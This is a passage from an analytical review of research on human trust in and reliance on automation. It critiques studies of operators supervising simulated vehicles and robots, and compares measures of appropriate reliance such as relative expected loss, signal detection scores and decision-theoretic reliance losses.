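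This is plausible, but operators of the medium vehicle may have had little to gain by adjusting. Suppose each vehicle fires every 10 seconds and one hit kills an enemy. A bad vehicle that hits one time in ten needs 100 seconds per enemy on average, and a medium vehicle that hits half the time needs 20. Driving either vehicle closer takes 20 seconds and raises its hit rate to four in five, after which it needs another 12.5 seconds, or 32.5 in all. Driving closer therefore saves 67.5 seconds per enemy with the bad vehicle, or almost seven minutes over six enemies, but adds 12.5 seconds per enemy with the medium vehicle.

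In this example, an operator who understood the medium vehicle perfectly would leave it alone on every mission, so mission times would not improve. The lack of improvement at medium competence could therefore mean either that operators never learned what to do or that they did the right thing all along. The missing hit rates would help distinguish between these explanations.

The other results suggest little room for improvement. Trust in the medium vehicle was only about five points below trust in the high-competence one, and participants predicted the two equally well. If the medium vehicle was nearly as good as the best one, its mission times may already have been close to the shortest possible, which is called a ceiling effect. The slight decline in trust at medium competence is the best evidence that something about the vehicle bothered operators, but Freedy and colleagues do not test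 whether that decline could be due to chance.

Even at low competence, it is unclear whether operators became better at judging when to intervene or just better at driving with the joystick. Freedy and colleagues take the falling workload as a sign that operators became more capable of handling the vehicle manually. Better manual driving would shorten missions most at low competence, where operators had the most driving to do, and hardly at all at medium competence. It would therefore produce the same pattern of results even if operators' judgement did not improve.

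Counting the overrides in each mission and recording how long each one took would help to distinguish better driving from better judgement about when to intervene. If operators overrode the vehicle just as often but took less time, they had probably become better drivers. If they stopped making overrides that weren't worth the time, their judgement had improved. MITPAS could log such events, but the published results give manual driving only by order, not by trial. The distinction matters for training because an operator who has mainly learned to drive the vehicle may not have learned when to rely on its automation.

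### First impressions

Freedy and colleagues concluded from the effect of order that operators who start with a bad vehicle become insensitive to later improvements. The researchers treated manual driving as an objective measure of trust, since an operator who takes the joystick presumably doubts that the vehicle will succeed by itself.

Distrust is only one possible reason for the extra driving. People who started at low competence had to use the joystick early and often, so driving may have become easy or habitual by the time they reached the better vehicles. Participants also rated their self-confidence, which could have helped to test this, but Freedy and colleagues report only the trust ratings. They also don't report whether trust depended on the order of the competence levels.

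Operators may also have had no good way to discover that the vehicle had improved. Suppose an operator has learned to drive up to every enemy before letting the vehicle fire. At close range, even a vehicle with poor aim hits fairly often. When the experimenters switch to the high-competence setting, she sees more hits but can't tell how well the vehicle now shoots from further away. To find out, she would have to let it fire from a distance for a while. If nobody told her about the switch, her caution was reasonable, even though it was no longer useful.

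Later research partly supports the idea that first impressions last. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), people used an intelligent system that gave either correct or wrong answers first. Among participants who knew the subject, those who saw wrong answers first started with low trust that stayed fairly low, and only 8 of 27 described even a slight increase. Good first impressions were less durable. Of the 28 who saw correct answers first, 21 said their trust had started high and then fallen. The order mattered only for participants who knew the subject. MITPAS operators probably resemble that group, since anyone can see whether a shot hits.

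Other evidence suggests that people can forgive a failure quickly. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed people online videos of a robot picking up and putting down objects. Some saw it drop an object, freeze, or choose the wrong object or destination, while others saw it succeed. Everyone then watched two more successes. After each video, participants bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. Failures lowered the robot's perceived reliability, but later successes restored it without any apology or explanation from the robot.

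The two findings are compatible. People watching the videos saw the robot fail once and then succeed, and because they couldn't take over from it, they always saw how it performed by itself. A MITPAS operator who started at low competence had five missions with 30 enemies to learn that the vehicle needed help, and may then have hidden its improvement by continuing to help it. Bad first impressions may last longer in supervisory control partly because operators can respond to them by intervening.

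Freedy and colleagues recommend training operators on a vehicle similar to the one they will later use, but their results don't fully support this. They show that the amount of manual driving depended on the order of the competence levels, but not that the extra driving made missions longer. At low competence, where driving closer was often the right choice, less driving might have been worse. They would need to show that operators trained on a similar vehicle finished sooner or chose their overrides better.

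### Trusting a machine to fail

Operators' trust in the vehicle rose by 20 points over the five low-competence missions, even though its setting stayed the same. Freedy and colleagues found this counterintuitive. Their explanation is that trust includes expectations about the level of performance as well as about success. Once an operator knows that the vehicle will make mistakes, "he or she trusts it to make those mistakes".

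Trust in Lee and See's sense concerns whether the machine will help. An operator can confidently predict that the vehicle will miss and still expect no help from it. People also call this kind of confidence "trust", as when someone trusts a friend to be late. It is useful, because an operator who knows that the vehicle will miss can plan to drive it closer.

The situation awareness results also fit poorly with the explanation that operators trusted the low-competence vehicle because they had learned what it would do, since they predicted its behaviour less well than that of the other vehicles. Freedy and colleagues suggest that it was harder to predict because its firing was less consistent. Yet when they explain mission times and trust, they describe the low-competence vehicle's behaviour as distinct and the medium-competence vehicle's as hard to interpret.

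Their prediction question was too crude to settle the matter. Suppose the vehicle fires four times a minute and one hit kills. If it hits half the time, each shot is unpredictable, but the chance of at least one kill in the next minute is about 94 per cent (1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.94), so "yes" is nearly always the right answer. If it hits one time in ten, each shot is easy to predict, but the chance of a kill in the next minute is about 34 per cent (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34), so an operator who always answers "no" will be right only 66 per cent of the time. Operators could therefore understand the bad vehicle's aim well and still score close to the 60 per cent observed. In the experiment, the answer also depended on whether the operator was about to intervene. Asking whether the next shot would hit would have been a better test.

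Two simpler explanations for the rise in trust don't assume that operators trusted the vehicle to fail. If operators learned to drive the vehicle closer, as Freedy and colleagues believe, they also saw its shots hit more often. Their ratings may have followed those hits, even though the vehicle's aim from a distance was as bad as before. Or they may have rated how well the mission went, since missions became shorter and less demanding over the same five trials.

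The rise made the ratings less useful for telling good vehicles from bad ones. Ratings of the low- and high-competence vehicles differed by about 32 points after the first mission at each level but only about 12 after the fifth, although the difference in the vehicles' aim had not changed. In Lee and See's terms, the ratings had poorer resolution. Someone who saw only the final ratings might conclude that the low-competence vehicle was nearly as good as the others and could be left to work alone, but its operators may have rated it highly because they knew how to help it.

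Freedy and colleagues' less surprising finding, that people trust a more competent vehicle more, has better support elsewhere. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011), co-written by de Visser, who worked on MITPAS, combined earlier studies of trust in robots. In experiments, better robot performance raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations, although this figure comes from only two studies, neither of them the MITPAS experiment. Across five correlational studies, the average correlation between performance and trust was 0.34.

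This meta-analysis can't show whether people trust predictable failure, because it groups reliability, predictability and failure rates in one category. The MITPAS experiment has a similar limitation, since changing how often the vehicle hit also changed how predictable it was. Researchers could separate the two by comparing two vehicles that hit equally often, one that misses only beyond 100 metres and one that misses at random. Participants would first watch without being able to intervene, so they couldn't improve the results. If they put more trust in the vehicle that missed only beyond 100 metres, its predictability would be the likely reason.

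A machine can also make its failures more predictable by warning of them. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, uses the term "assurance" for any property or behaviour of an artificial agent that affects a user's trust. His examples include a ground vehicle that reports its chance of success or warns the operator that a mission is not going as expected. Researchers could give such warnings to only some operators and keep the vehicle's aim the same for everyone. They would also need to ask participants separately whether they expected the vehicle to succeed and whether they could tell when it would fail, because a single trust rating combines the two answers.

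## Measuring whether an operator relies on automation appropriately

Trust and reliance can differ, so a trust rating doesn't show whether an operator was right to leave a vehicle alone or to take over. Freedy and colleagues therefore supplemented their trust ratings with a score based on overrides. The score has serious faults, and there are better ways to measure whether reliance is appropriate.

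### Trust questionnaires

Freedy and colleagues adapted their questions about trust and self-confidence from Lee and Moray (1992). They measured trust with a single question, asking operators how well they trusted the vehicle. In *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (2023), a meta-analysis of trust questionnaires, Razin and Feigh found that single questions like this are still common.

A single question is quick to answer, but researchers can't check it for internal consistency, which is how well the answers to several questions about the same thing agree. Researchers usually measure this with Cronbach's alpha. Razin and Feigh recommend an alpha above 0.7 for a new scale and above 0.8 for an established one, but below 0.95, because a higher value suggests that some questions are redundant. A high alpha doesn't show that the questions measure the right thing. For example, four questions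 about whether a vehicle seems friendly might have an excellent alpha without measuring whether operators trust its aim.

Lewis, Sycara and Walker, in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, name only three systematically developed and validated scales of trust in automation. Researchers wrote most of the others for a single study and relied on "face validity", meaning the questions looked sensible. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, add that a few popular scales dominate the field, some of them possibly flawed, and that newcomers tend to write their own. As a result, two studies that report "trust" may have measured different things. For instance, operators' answers about whether the designers meant well would probably stay the same however often the vehicle missed, so a scale full of such questions would be a poor way to detect a change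 in the vehicle's competence.

Timing is another problem, as it is for workload ratings. Kohn and colleagues doubt that infrequent ratings can capture an attitude that changes during the interaction, but more frequent ratings would interrupt the task.

Even a perfect trust scale wouldn't settle whether an operator relies on automation appropriately. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured people's reliance on AI advice, 20 of which also collected subjective ratings. They conclude that ratings of trust and confidence don't necessarily reveal whether that reliance is appropriate. Someone may report high trust in a system mainly because it agrees with them, even when both are wrong.

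### Relative expected loss

Freedy and colleagues call their override score an objective measure of trust. It is really a measure of reliance, since it counts overrides. The idea is that a rational operator decides whether to leave the robot in control by considering how it has behaved and what could go wrong. The score is called relative expected loss (REL):

REL = (P₁C₁ + P₂C₂ + … + PₙCₙ) / K

Here n is the number of trials and K is the number of times the operator overrode the robot. Each product PC is the expected loss from leaving the robot in control on that trial. Freedy and colleagues don't define P and C separately, but P is presumably the chance that the robot fails and C the resulting loss.

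Suppose there are ten trials and each failure loses 50 seconds. If the vehicle fails 40 per cent of the time, the total expected loss is 10 × 0.4 × 50 = 200 seconds. An operator who overrides it twice has a REL of 100, and one who overrides it eight times has a REL of 25. A vehicle that fails only 5 per cent of the time has a total expected loss of 25 seconds, so one override gives a REL of 25 and ten give 2.5. In Freedy and colleagues' terms, the operator with a REL of 100 is over-trusting, because she seldom intervenes although the expected loss is high, and the one with a REL of 2.5 is under-trusting.

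REL is undefined for an operator who never overrides the vehicle, because K is zero. It therefore can't be used to tell whether she is dangerously complacent or is right to rely on a vehicle that performs well enough.

REL also doesn't depend on which trials the operator overrides the vehicle. Suppose the vehicle has a 75 per cent chance of failing on five of the ten trials, where the targets are far away, and a 5 per cent chance on the other five, where they are near. The total expected loss is again 200 seconds. An operator who overrides the vehicle on the five distant targets has a REL of 40, and so does an operator who overrides it on the five near targets and leaves the distant ones to the vehicle.

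Freedy and colleagues tried the score on one participant, who controlled the vehicle at a wide range of competence settings. They plotted the expected loss on each trial against an override score and labelled three clusters as over-trust, under-trust and proper trust. They ran no statistical tests and presented the clusters as ideas for later experiments. They also wrote that the chart shows that some operators over-trust or under-trust, but every point came from the same person, so at most it shows that this person intervened too little on some trials and too much on others.

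The chart is also hard to interpret. According to the text, the values on its horizontal axis come from the formula that divides by the number of overrides. If so, each extra override moves a point left as well as up, which would create a pattern even if the participant intervened at random. The override scores run into the hundreds, too high to be a simple count of overrides in one mission, and Freedy and colleagues don't explain how they calculated them.

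### The expected-value rule

A better starting point is to compare the two options directly. The operator should take over when leaving the vehicle alone has the higher expected cost:

P(vehicle fails) × C > T + P(operator fails) × C

T is the time it takes to intervene, and C is again the time lost to a failure. If C is 50 seconds, T is 15 seconds, and the operator never fails after taking over, she should intervene whenever the vehicle's chance of failure is above 15/50, or 30 per cent.

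By this rule, the operator in the first example should override the poor vehicle on all ten trials and the good one on none. The table gives the expected time lost to failures and interventions combined, assuming the chance of failure is the same on every trial.

| Vehicle's chance of failure | Overrides in ten trials | REL | Expected time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 | 100 | 190 s |
| 40% | 8 | 25 | 160 s |
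| 40% | 10 | 20 | 150 s |
| 5% | 0 | undefined | 25 s |
| 5% | 1 | 25 | 37.5 s |
| 5% | 10 | 2.5 | 150 s |

The best operator of the good vehicle has no REL score. The size of a change in REL is also a misleading guide to the time saved. Moving from two overrides to eight with the poor vehicle cuts REL by 75 points but saves only 30 seconds, while moving from ten overrides to one with the good vehicle changes REL by 22.5 points and saves almost two minutes.

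The right threshold also depends on the operator. If she misses one time in ten after taking over, she loses 15 + 0.1 × 50 = 20 seconds per intervention on average, and the threshold rises to 40 per cent. If she also needs 25 seconds to drive closer instead of 15, it rises to 60 per cent. She should then not override the poor vehicle, even though a faster operator should override it every time.

This is a problem for Freedy and colleagues' plan to score operators against an expert. They proposed to have an expert use the system, treat the cluster of the expert's results on the chart as the region of rational behaviour, and measure how far each operator's REL was from the expert's. Instructors would use that distance to decide what feedback to give. But an expert who is quick with the joystick should intervene more often than a trainee who is slower, so a trainee who copied the expert's overrides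 could lose time. Each operator needs a standard based on her own speed and accuracy.

In a simulator, researchers can estimate the vehicle's chance of failure by saving the state of the mission just before the operator decides, then simulating the rest of the mission 100 times without her intervention. If the vehicle fails in 35 of those runs, its chance of failure was about 35 per cent. This avoids judging her decision by a single lucky or unlucky outcome. But she may not have had the information to estimate that chance. If a malfunction didn't appear on her display, the results may suggest she should have intervened even though she could see no reason to. A fair test of her judgement therefore has to compare her decision with the best one she could have made from the display, while a test of the whole system can use the best decision possible from all the data.

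### Signal detection applied to overrides

Once researchers know which overrides were worth making, they can use signal detection theory, a method for analysing how well people distinguish a signal from background noise. Here the signal is an occasion on which taking over gives the better expected result. An operator who takes over on such an occasion scores a "hit", while taking over when the vehicle was better left alone is a "false alarm".

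The hit rate H is the share of needed overrides that she made, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of other occasions on which she took over anyway. Two scores come from these rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the operator distinguishes occasions when she should take over from those when she shouldn't. Bias, c, measures how readily she takes over in general. It is negative if she tends to take over and positive if she tends to hold back.

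Suppose that four operators each face ten occasions on which they should take over and ten on which they shouldn't:

| Operator | Hits | False alarms | Total overrides | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8 | 2 | 10 | 1.50 | 0 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Cara | 9 | 6 | 15 | 0.87 | −0.66 |
| Dan | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.87 | 0.66 |

Ann and Ben made the same number of overrides, so they would have the same REL if they faced the same risks. But Ann usually recognised when an override was needed, while Ben did no better than chance. Cara made three times as many overrides as Dan, although they were equally good at telling when one was needed.

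These scores include a correction for small samples. Without it, an operator with ten hits out of ten would have an infinite d′, because z is infinite at 100 per cent. The correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of occasions, so Ann's hit rate becomes 8.5/11, or 77 per cent. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of how well people distinguish AI teammates from human ones, uses the same correction.

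With the correction, a perfect operator scores 3.38 on ten occasions of each kind but only 2.77 on five, so researchers can fairly compare only operators who faced the same numbers of each kind. Small samples also make the score unstable. If Ann had made one fewer hit, her sensitivity would have dropped from 1.50 to 1.22. For a vehicle that rarely needs help, researchers would have to stage failures to collect enough occasions.

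The best bias depends on how often the vehicle needs help and how much time overrides save or waste, so it is not always zero. Suppose that a needed override saves 35 seconds on average and an unneeded one wastes 15. If the vehicle needs help on 5 per cent of occasions, occasions when it doesn't need help are 19 times as common as those when it does. The operator should then take over only if what she sees is at least 19 × 15/35, or about eight, times as likely when the vehicle needs help as when it doesn't. If the vehicle needs help on 40 per cent of occasions, the threshold falls to 1.5 × 15/35, or about 0.6, so she should take over even when what she sees slightly suggests that it doesn't need help. An operator who has the same bias with two vehicles that differ this much in how often they need help will therefore have the wrong bias for at least one of them.

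*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies a similar model to people who accept or reject an AI's advice. When the person and the AI are about equally accurate, a neutral bias gives the best results. When the AI is more accurate, people do better if they lean towards accepting its advice, and the benefit grows as they get better at telling good advice from bad. Leaning towards acceptance can harm performance when the person is more accurate.

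### Alarms and silence

An operator can depend on a vehicle's alarm in two ways. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds. Reliance, in a narrower sense than elsewhere in this subject, is carrying on with other work while the alarm is silent. Lewis and colleagues list the two separately among the effects that researchers have reported, but a count of overrides combines them.

Suppose a vehicle develops a fault in 10 of 100 minutes. The alarm sounds in 8 of those minutes and also in 12 minutes without a fault. One operator acts on all 20 alarms and never intervenes during the 80 silent minutes. Another acts on 5 alarms and intervenes in 15 silent minutes. Both intervene 20 times, but the first operator's compliance with alarms and reliance on silence are both 100 per cent, while the second's are 25 and 81 per cent.

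If an unattended fault loses 50 seconds and intervening takes 10, ignoring an alarm loses 20 seconds on average, because 40 per cent of alarms are real. Ignoring a minute without an alarm loses an average of 1.25 seconds, because only 2 of the 80 such minutes contain a fault. Under the expected-value rule, the operator should therefore act on every alarm and otherwise leave the vehicle alone.

High compliance is not always right, though. In the earlier example of a warning system for very rare faults, only about one alarm in eleven was real. Assuming the same time losses, an operator who ignored such an alarm would lose about 4.5 seconds on average, less than the 10 seconds needed to respond, so the best compliance rate would be zero.

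The two scores also help diagnose different mistakes. Lewis and colleagues describe errors of omission, in which people fail to respond to a critical situation, and errors of commission, in which they follow the automation's advice without examining all the information they have. An operator who relies too much on the automation's silence tends to make errors of omission, while one who complies too readily tends to make errors of commission. An operator can have either problem or both.

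### Too much reliance or the wrong occasions

Much of the recent research on appropriate reliance concerns people who get advice from an AI and make the final decision themselves. It usually defines appropriate reliance as following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that this definition does not distinguish between two problems, since people may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or may follow it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. The definition also treats all errors alike, whether the AI was slightly or far less likely than the person to be right.

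Their own measure starts with the cases in which the person and the AI disagree. The reliance level is the share of those cases in which the person chooses the AI's answer. They then compare the person's performance with three standards:

- The baseline is the result of always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better.
- The benchmark is the result of choosing the answer with the higher expected payoff in each case.
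- The constrained benchmark is the best possible result for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the person did.

The gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the constrained benchmark and the person's actual result is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, so a loss of 1 equals the whole benefit of combining the person and the AI perfectly.

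The same method can be adapted to overrides. In the earlier example with five distant and five near targets, each override loses 15 seconds. Never intervening loses 200 seconds and always intervening loses 150, so the baseline is 150 seconds. Overriding only on the distant targets loses 87.5 seconds, which is the benchmark. The gap between the baseline and the benchmark is 62.5 seconds.

| Overrides on distant targets | Overrides on near targets | Expected time lost | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
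|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 87.5 s | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 112.5 s | 0.40 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 157.5 s | 0 | 1.12 |

The operator who made seven overrides intervened too often, but chose the right occasions first and lost only 25 seconds more than necessary. The operator who made three overrides on distant targets and two on near ones intervened the right number of times, but on the wrong occasions, and would have done better by taking over every time. Telling her to trust the vehicle more or less would not help her choose when to intervene.

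Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they re-analysed an experiment by Bansal and others, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal's team suspected that explanations of the AI's answers had led people to over-rely on it. Guo's team confirmed that people followed the AI more often than they should have, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the performance loss came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions.

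In another re-analysed experiment, people had to detect fake hotel reviews. Participants did better when they were told how accurate the AI was than when they were shown a heatmap explaining its answer. The reliance loss was similar in both conditions, but the discrimination loss was smaller for those who knew the AI's accuracy.

The size of these losses depends on how researchers estimate the best possible decisions. Almost every case in such data is unique, so Guo and colleagues' main calculation in effect lets the ideal decision-maker know in advance who was right in each one. Nobody could know this, so the calculation tends to exaggerate the discrimination loss. When the researchers repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which removes much of this advantage, they reached the same conclusions.

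Researchers still have not settled on one way to measure appropriate reliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten count how often people accept wrong advice from an AI or reject correct advice. Another ten compare people's decisions before and after they see the advice. The remaining two assess whether the AI's influence on the decision was beneficial or harmful.

Comparing people's decisions before and after they see the AI's advice gives two scores. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI is wrong. Both scores leave out cases in which the person's first answer matched the AI's because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, the final answer in those cases doesn't show whether the person relied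 on the AI. Counting every final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance would include cases in which the person ignored the advice and made the same mistake independently.

These scores are difficult to use with supervised vehicles because the operator must make a decision before seeing the automation's advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments included this step. A MITPAS operator usually doesn't make such a decision, because the vehicle selects a target and fires without waiting for her. Researchers could pause the simulation beforehand and ask what she would do, as they do in SAGAT to measure situation awareness, but the question may make her watch more closely than usual. Signal detection and the losses adapted from Guo and colleagues need only a record of her overrides and an estimate of what would have happened without them.

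### Whether good performance depends on calibrated trust

Lewis and colleagues write that operators' trust should be well calibrated for a human-automation system to perform at its best, and they blame accidents on poor calibration. Calibration surely helps an operator who would otherwise stop watching an unreliable vehicle, but it is less certain that performance depends on it.

One reason is that trust is only part of the decision to rely on automation. Under the expected-value rule, an operator whose trust is perfectly calibrated still needs to know how bad a failure would be, how long it takes to intervene and how well she would do the task herself.

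Lee and Moray's comparison of trust with self-confidence suggests that operators take their own ability into account. Lewis and colleagues describe another study in which the difference between trust and self-confidence was the only predictor of reliance. They also describe a study with a higher level of automation that did not find the expected relation.

An operator can also be well calibrated on average and still choose poorly when to rely on automation. Suppose an operator and a target recogniser disagree about whether 15 vehicles are friendly or hostile, and the recogniser is right about 10. The operator knows that it is right two-thirds of the time when they disagree, so she follows it in 10 of the 15 cases. Her estimate of its accuracy is exact and, in a sense, her reliance matches that accuracy. But if she is right in 7 of those 10 cases and in 2 of the 5 where she follows her own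 judgement, she gets 9 right in total. She would have got 10 right by always following the recogniser.

Guo and colleagues' re-analysis of the law-school questions suggests that this can happen in practice, because following the AI at the right overall rate would have recovered little of the loss. This evidence is indirect because it compares people's choices with the best choices, not with their trust. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help people recognise when the AI is likely to fail, instead of adjusting their general trust in it. In Lee and See's terms, the operator needs specific trust more than the right average level of trust.

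Recent driving studies show that reliance depends on more than trust. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, had 16 people drive a simulated car through a town with several construction zones. Drivers could switch the automation on or off at any time. At some red lights and stop signs, they rated their trust, the risk of an accident and their mental workload from 0 to 100.

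The researchers then fitted a separate model to each driver. In this model, drivers use the automation if their trust or workload is above a personal threshold, or if the risk they perceive is below one. Trust alone accounted for changes in reliance for six drivers, perceived risk alone for three, and both together for two. Trust and workload both mattered for another driver. The researchers found no relevant threshold for the remaining four.

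Workload mattered for only one driver in 16, which is weak evidence that workload affects reliance. Jeevanandam and Jain point out that the drivers had no second task, so watching the automation may not have been demanding enough to affect their choice. An operator supervising four vehicles while using a radio might behave differently.

The models were also less successful than they first appeared. They matched the driver's use of the automation more than 80 per cent of the time for 13 of the 16 drivers. But for one of those 13, the model reached 90 per cent without predicting any change in use, presumably because the driver seldom made one. In a stricter test, the researchers fitted the models to the first half of the drive and used them to predict the second, but only for the seven drivers whose models had fitted best. Accuracy was above 80 per cent for four of them and between 36 and 67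 per cent for the other three.

Jeevanandam and Jain (2026), in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, report results from 20 drivers and again find that the states that influence reliance differ from person to person. The experiment has the same design and appears to include many of the same drivers, so it is not independent confirmation. Two of the 20 crashed, presumably while driving by hand, since the automation could complete the whole route without error. The drivers had not been told that it could do this.

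Because the automation never failed, the studies can't show whether drivers with better-calibrated trust perform better. But they do suggest why well-calibrated trust and good decisions don't always go together. Jeevanandam and Jain imagine one driver with a trust rating of 90 who uses the automation whenever the rating is above 30, and another with a rating of 50 and a threshold of 40. Both would leave the automation on, which was the right choice on this route, even though the second driver's rating is too low for a system that never fails.

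## How often and when operators should intervene

Under the expected-value rule, an operator should take over whenever doing so would lose less time on average than leaving the vehicle alone. The right number of overrides in a mission is the number of times this is true. But operators seldom know the probabilities and delays involved, so it helps to examine whether people who intervene often do better than people who rarely do, and whether waiting before intervening improves performance.

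### Rare, moderate and frequent intervention

*Modeling the Impact of Operator Trust* (Gao, Clare and colleagues, 2013) analysed an experiment in which pairs of operators supervised 24 simulated robots searching a building for 34 victims. Software planned the robots' routes. The operators watched the camera feeds, marked victims on a map, and could drive any robot by hand when they thought it necessary. Each pair completed three 25-minute trials in the same building, with the victims in different places each time.

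The researchers sorted 144 trials by how often operators drove robots by hand over the course of the mission. They set aside seven unusual trials, and the rest formed three groups with low, medium and high rates of intervention. The low group found significantly fewer victims than the other two. The high group intervened significantly more than the medium group but did not find significantly more victims.

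Operators who intervened frequently also reported more time pressure. Gao and colleagues summarise this as higher workload, but time pressure was the only one of the six NASA-TLX items that differed significantly between the groups, and the overall workload score did not differ significantly.

Operators chose how often to intervene, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and moderate intervention may not be the reason for the better results. Operators spent more time driving by hand in later trials, when they also knew the building better. If the low-intervention group contained many first trials, it may have found fewer victims partly because its operators didn't yet know the building. Gao and colleagues don't report how many first trials each group contained. Keen operators may also have driven more and watched the cameras more closely.

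The statistics probably also overstate how certain the results are. The comparison of groups has 134 error degrees of freedom, which is 137 trials minus three groups, so the researchers seem to have treated every trial as independent, although each person contributed up to three.

Operators who intervene more often might not find more victims, because they probably start with the robots that are most obviously wasting time. Once those are back on course, driving the others by hand gains less, and an operator who is driving one robot can't watch the other cameras properly. The best rate of intervention would then depend on how many robots were going wrong, and a better route planner would lower it.

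### Trust and overload as feedback loops

Gao and colleagues attribute the differences between the groups to trust. In interviews, many participants said that the route planner could not be trusted because robots kept returning to places they had already searched and left others unexplored. The researchers concluded from these comments and the increase in manual driving that operators lost trust over the three trials, but the paper includes no trust ratings. Operators might also have driven more by the third trial because they were getting to know the building and the controls.

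The researchers then built a computer model with two feedback loops. In the trust loop, the operator estimates the automation's capability by dividing the rate at which the team finds victims by the rate she expected. If she expected one victim a minute and the team finds one every two minutes, her estimate is 50 per cent. Her trust moves gradually towards that figure. As her trust falls, she drives by hand more, which helps the team find victims faster. That raises her estimate, so her trust recovers and she intervenes less.

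The overload loop limits how much intervention can help. The model converts the number of interventions into a workload between 0 and 100 per cent. Up to a workload of about 70 per cent, more interventions add more to the search. Above that level, the operator is overloaded and contributes less.

To reproduce the three groups, Gao and colleagues changed only the operators' starting trust and how quickly it adjusts. They set the speed with a time constant. In a standard model of gradual adjustment, this is the time needed to close about 63 per cent of the gap between trust and perceived capability. The last column of the table shows how much of a constant gap each group would close in one 25-minute trial if the time constant has this standard meaning.

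| Intervention rate | Starting trust | Time constant | Gap closed in 25 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 5,400 s | 24% |
| Medium | 60% | 3,600 s | 34% |
| High | 15% | 1,800 s | 57% |

All three time constants are longer than the 1,500-second trial. If an operator in the low group starts with 95 per cent trust and sees a capability of 50 per cent throughout, her trust falls only to 84 per cent by the end. The differences between the groups therefore come largely from the starting values, and the trust loop has little time to correct them.

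The model's final victim counts were within 2.3 per cent of the real averages for all three groups, but this does not show that trust caused the differences between the groups. The researchers chose a starting trust of 15 per cent for the high group because it made the model's output resemble that group's behaviour, not because they had measured it. Calling the same number "willingness to leave the driving to the robots" would have produced the same results. After a general fit to the average operator, they also adjusted six values, two for each group, to match three final scores.

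The curve for the total number of victims found is easy to match because it can only rise and it flattens as fewer victims remain. The model did less well with the number of interventions, which trust is supposed to affect. It accounted for 81 per cent of the variation over time in the medium group, but 41 per cent in the high group and 20 per cent in the low group. Gao and colleagues reasonably argue that the low group's intervention rate hardly varied, so there was little for the model to explain.

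The model also doesn't provide independent evidence of overload, because the researchers added the assumption that too many interventions stop helping after seeing that the high group found no more victims than the medium group. They acknowledge that fitting one data set is not enough to validate the model.

The model assumes that the operator's expectations stay fixed, but the rate of finding victims drops as the search nears its end. Operators in the model therefore lose trust even if the robots search as well as before. Real operators may understand that the last few victims are harder to find. A better test would give some pairs a good route planner and others a poor one, ask for trust ratings during the mission, and check whether the ratings change before the interventions do.

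In the model, as in relative expected loss, only the number of interventions counts, not which robot the operator helps or when.

### When novices and experienced operators step in

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, studied timing more directly. They had 27 people supervise a simulated tracked robot exploring four tunnel systems. The robot's movements were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same events until they intervened. Participants could intervene only once per mission, by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. The simulation then stopped, and the researchers later ran it forward to see how much of the tunnel the robot would have explored.

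The researchers designed a failure into each mission, such as the robot getting stuck in a narrow tunnel. In the tunnel, they defined the right time to intervene as 10 seconds after the robot got stuck. The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced participants, who acted closer to the time of the designed failures. Novices tended to react to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping near a wall. Experienced participants more often gave the robot time to recover on its own.

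In three of the four missions, human help generally increased the area explored, and experienced participants explored the most. Jiang and colleagues report that, across all four missions, the experienced and intermediate groups significantly outperformed both the novices and the robot alone. The novices did not differ significantly from the robot alone, and some of their interventions made performance worse.

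In the remaining mission, the robot explored more without help. It had no serious trouble until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. Those who had already used their single intervention could not correct it.

Experienced participants' better results may have come more from where they placed their waypoints than from waiting to intervene. They tended to direct the robot away from the obstacle, while in one mission novices and intermediates sent it into a narrow tunnel where it was likely to struggle. Participants could also intervene only once, which made acting early riskier than in a real mission, where an operator who steps in too soon can step in again later.

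Five people are too few to represent experienced operators in general. Some had used this simulator for years, so they may have known how its designers expected the robot to fail. That knowledge could partly explain why the group waited until close to the designed failure to intervene.

Jiang and colleagues also seem to have treated each person's four interventions as independent in their statistical analysis. Four missions for each of 27 people make 108 interventions, and subtracting the 12 combinations of mission and expertise leaves 96, the number of error degrees of freedom they report. But someone who waits a long time in one mission will probably do so in the next. A test that allowed for this would compare the three groups using differences between people, with only 27 − 3 = 24 error degrees of freedom, and the result for timing could well be weaker.

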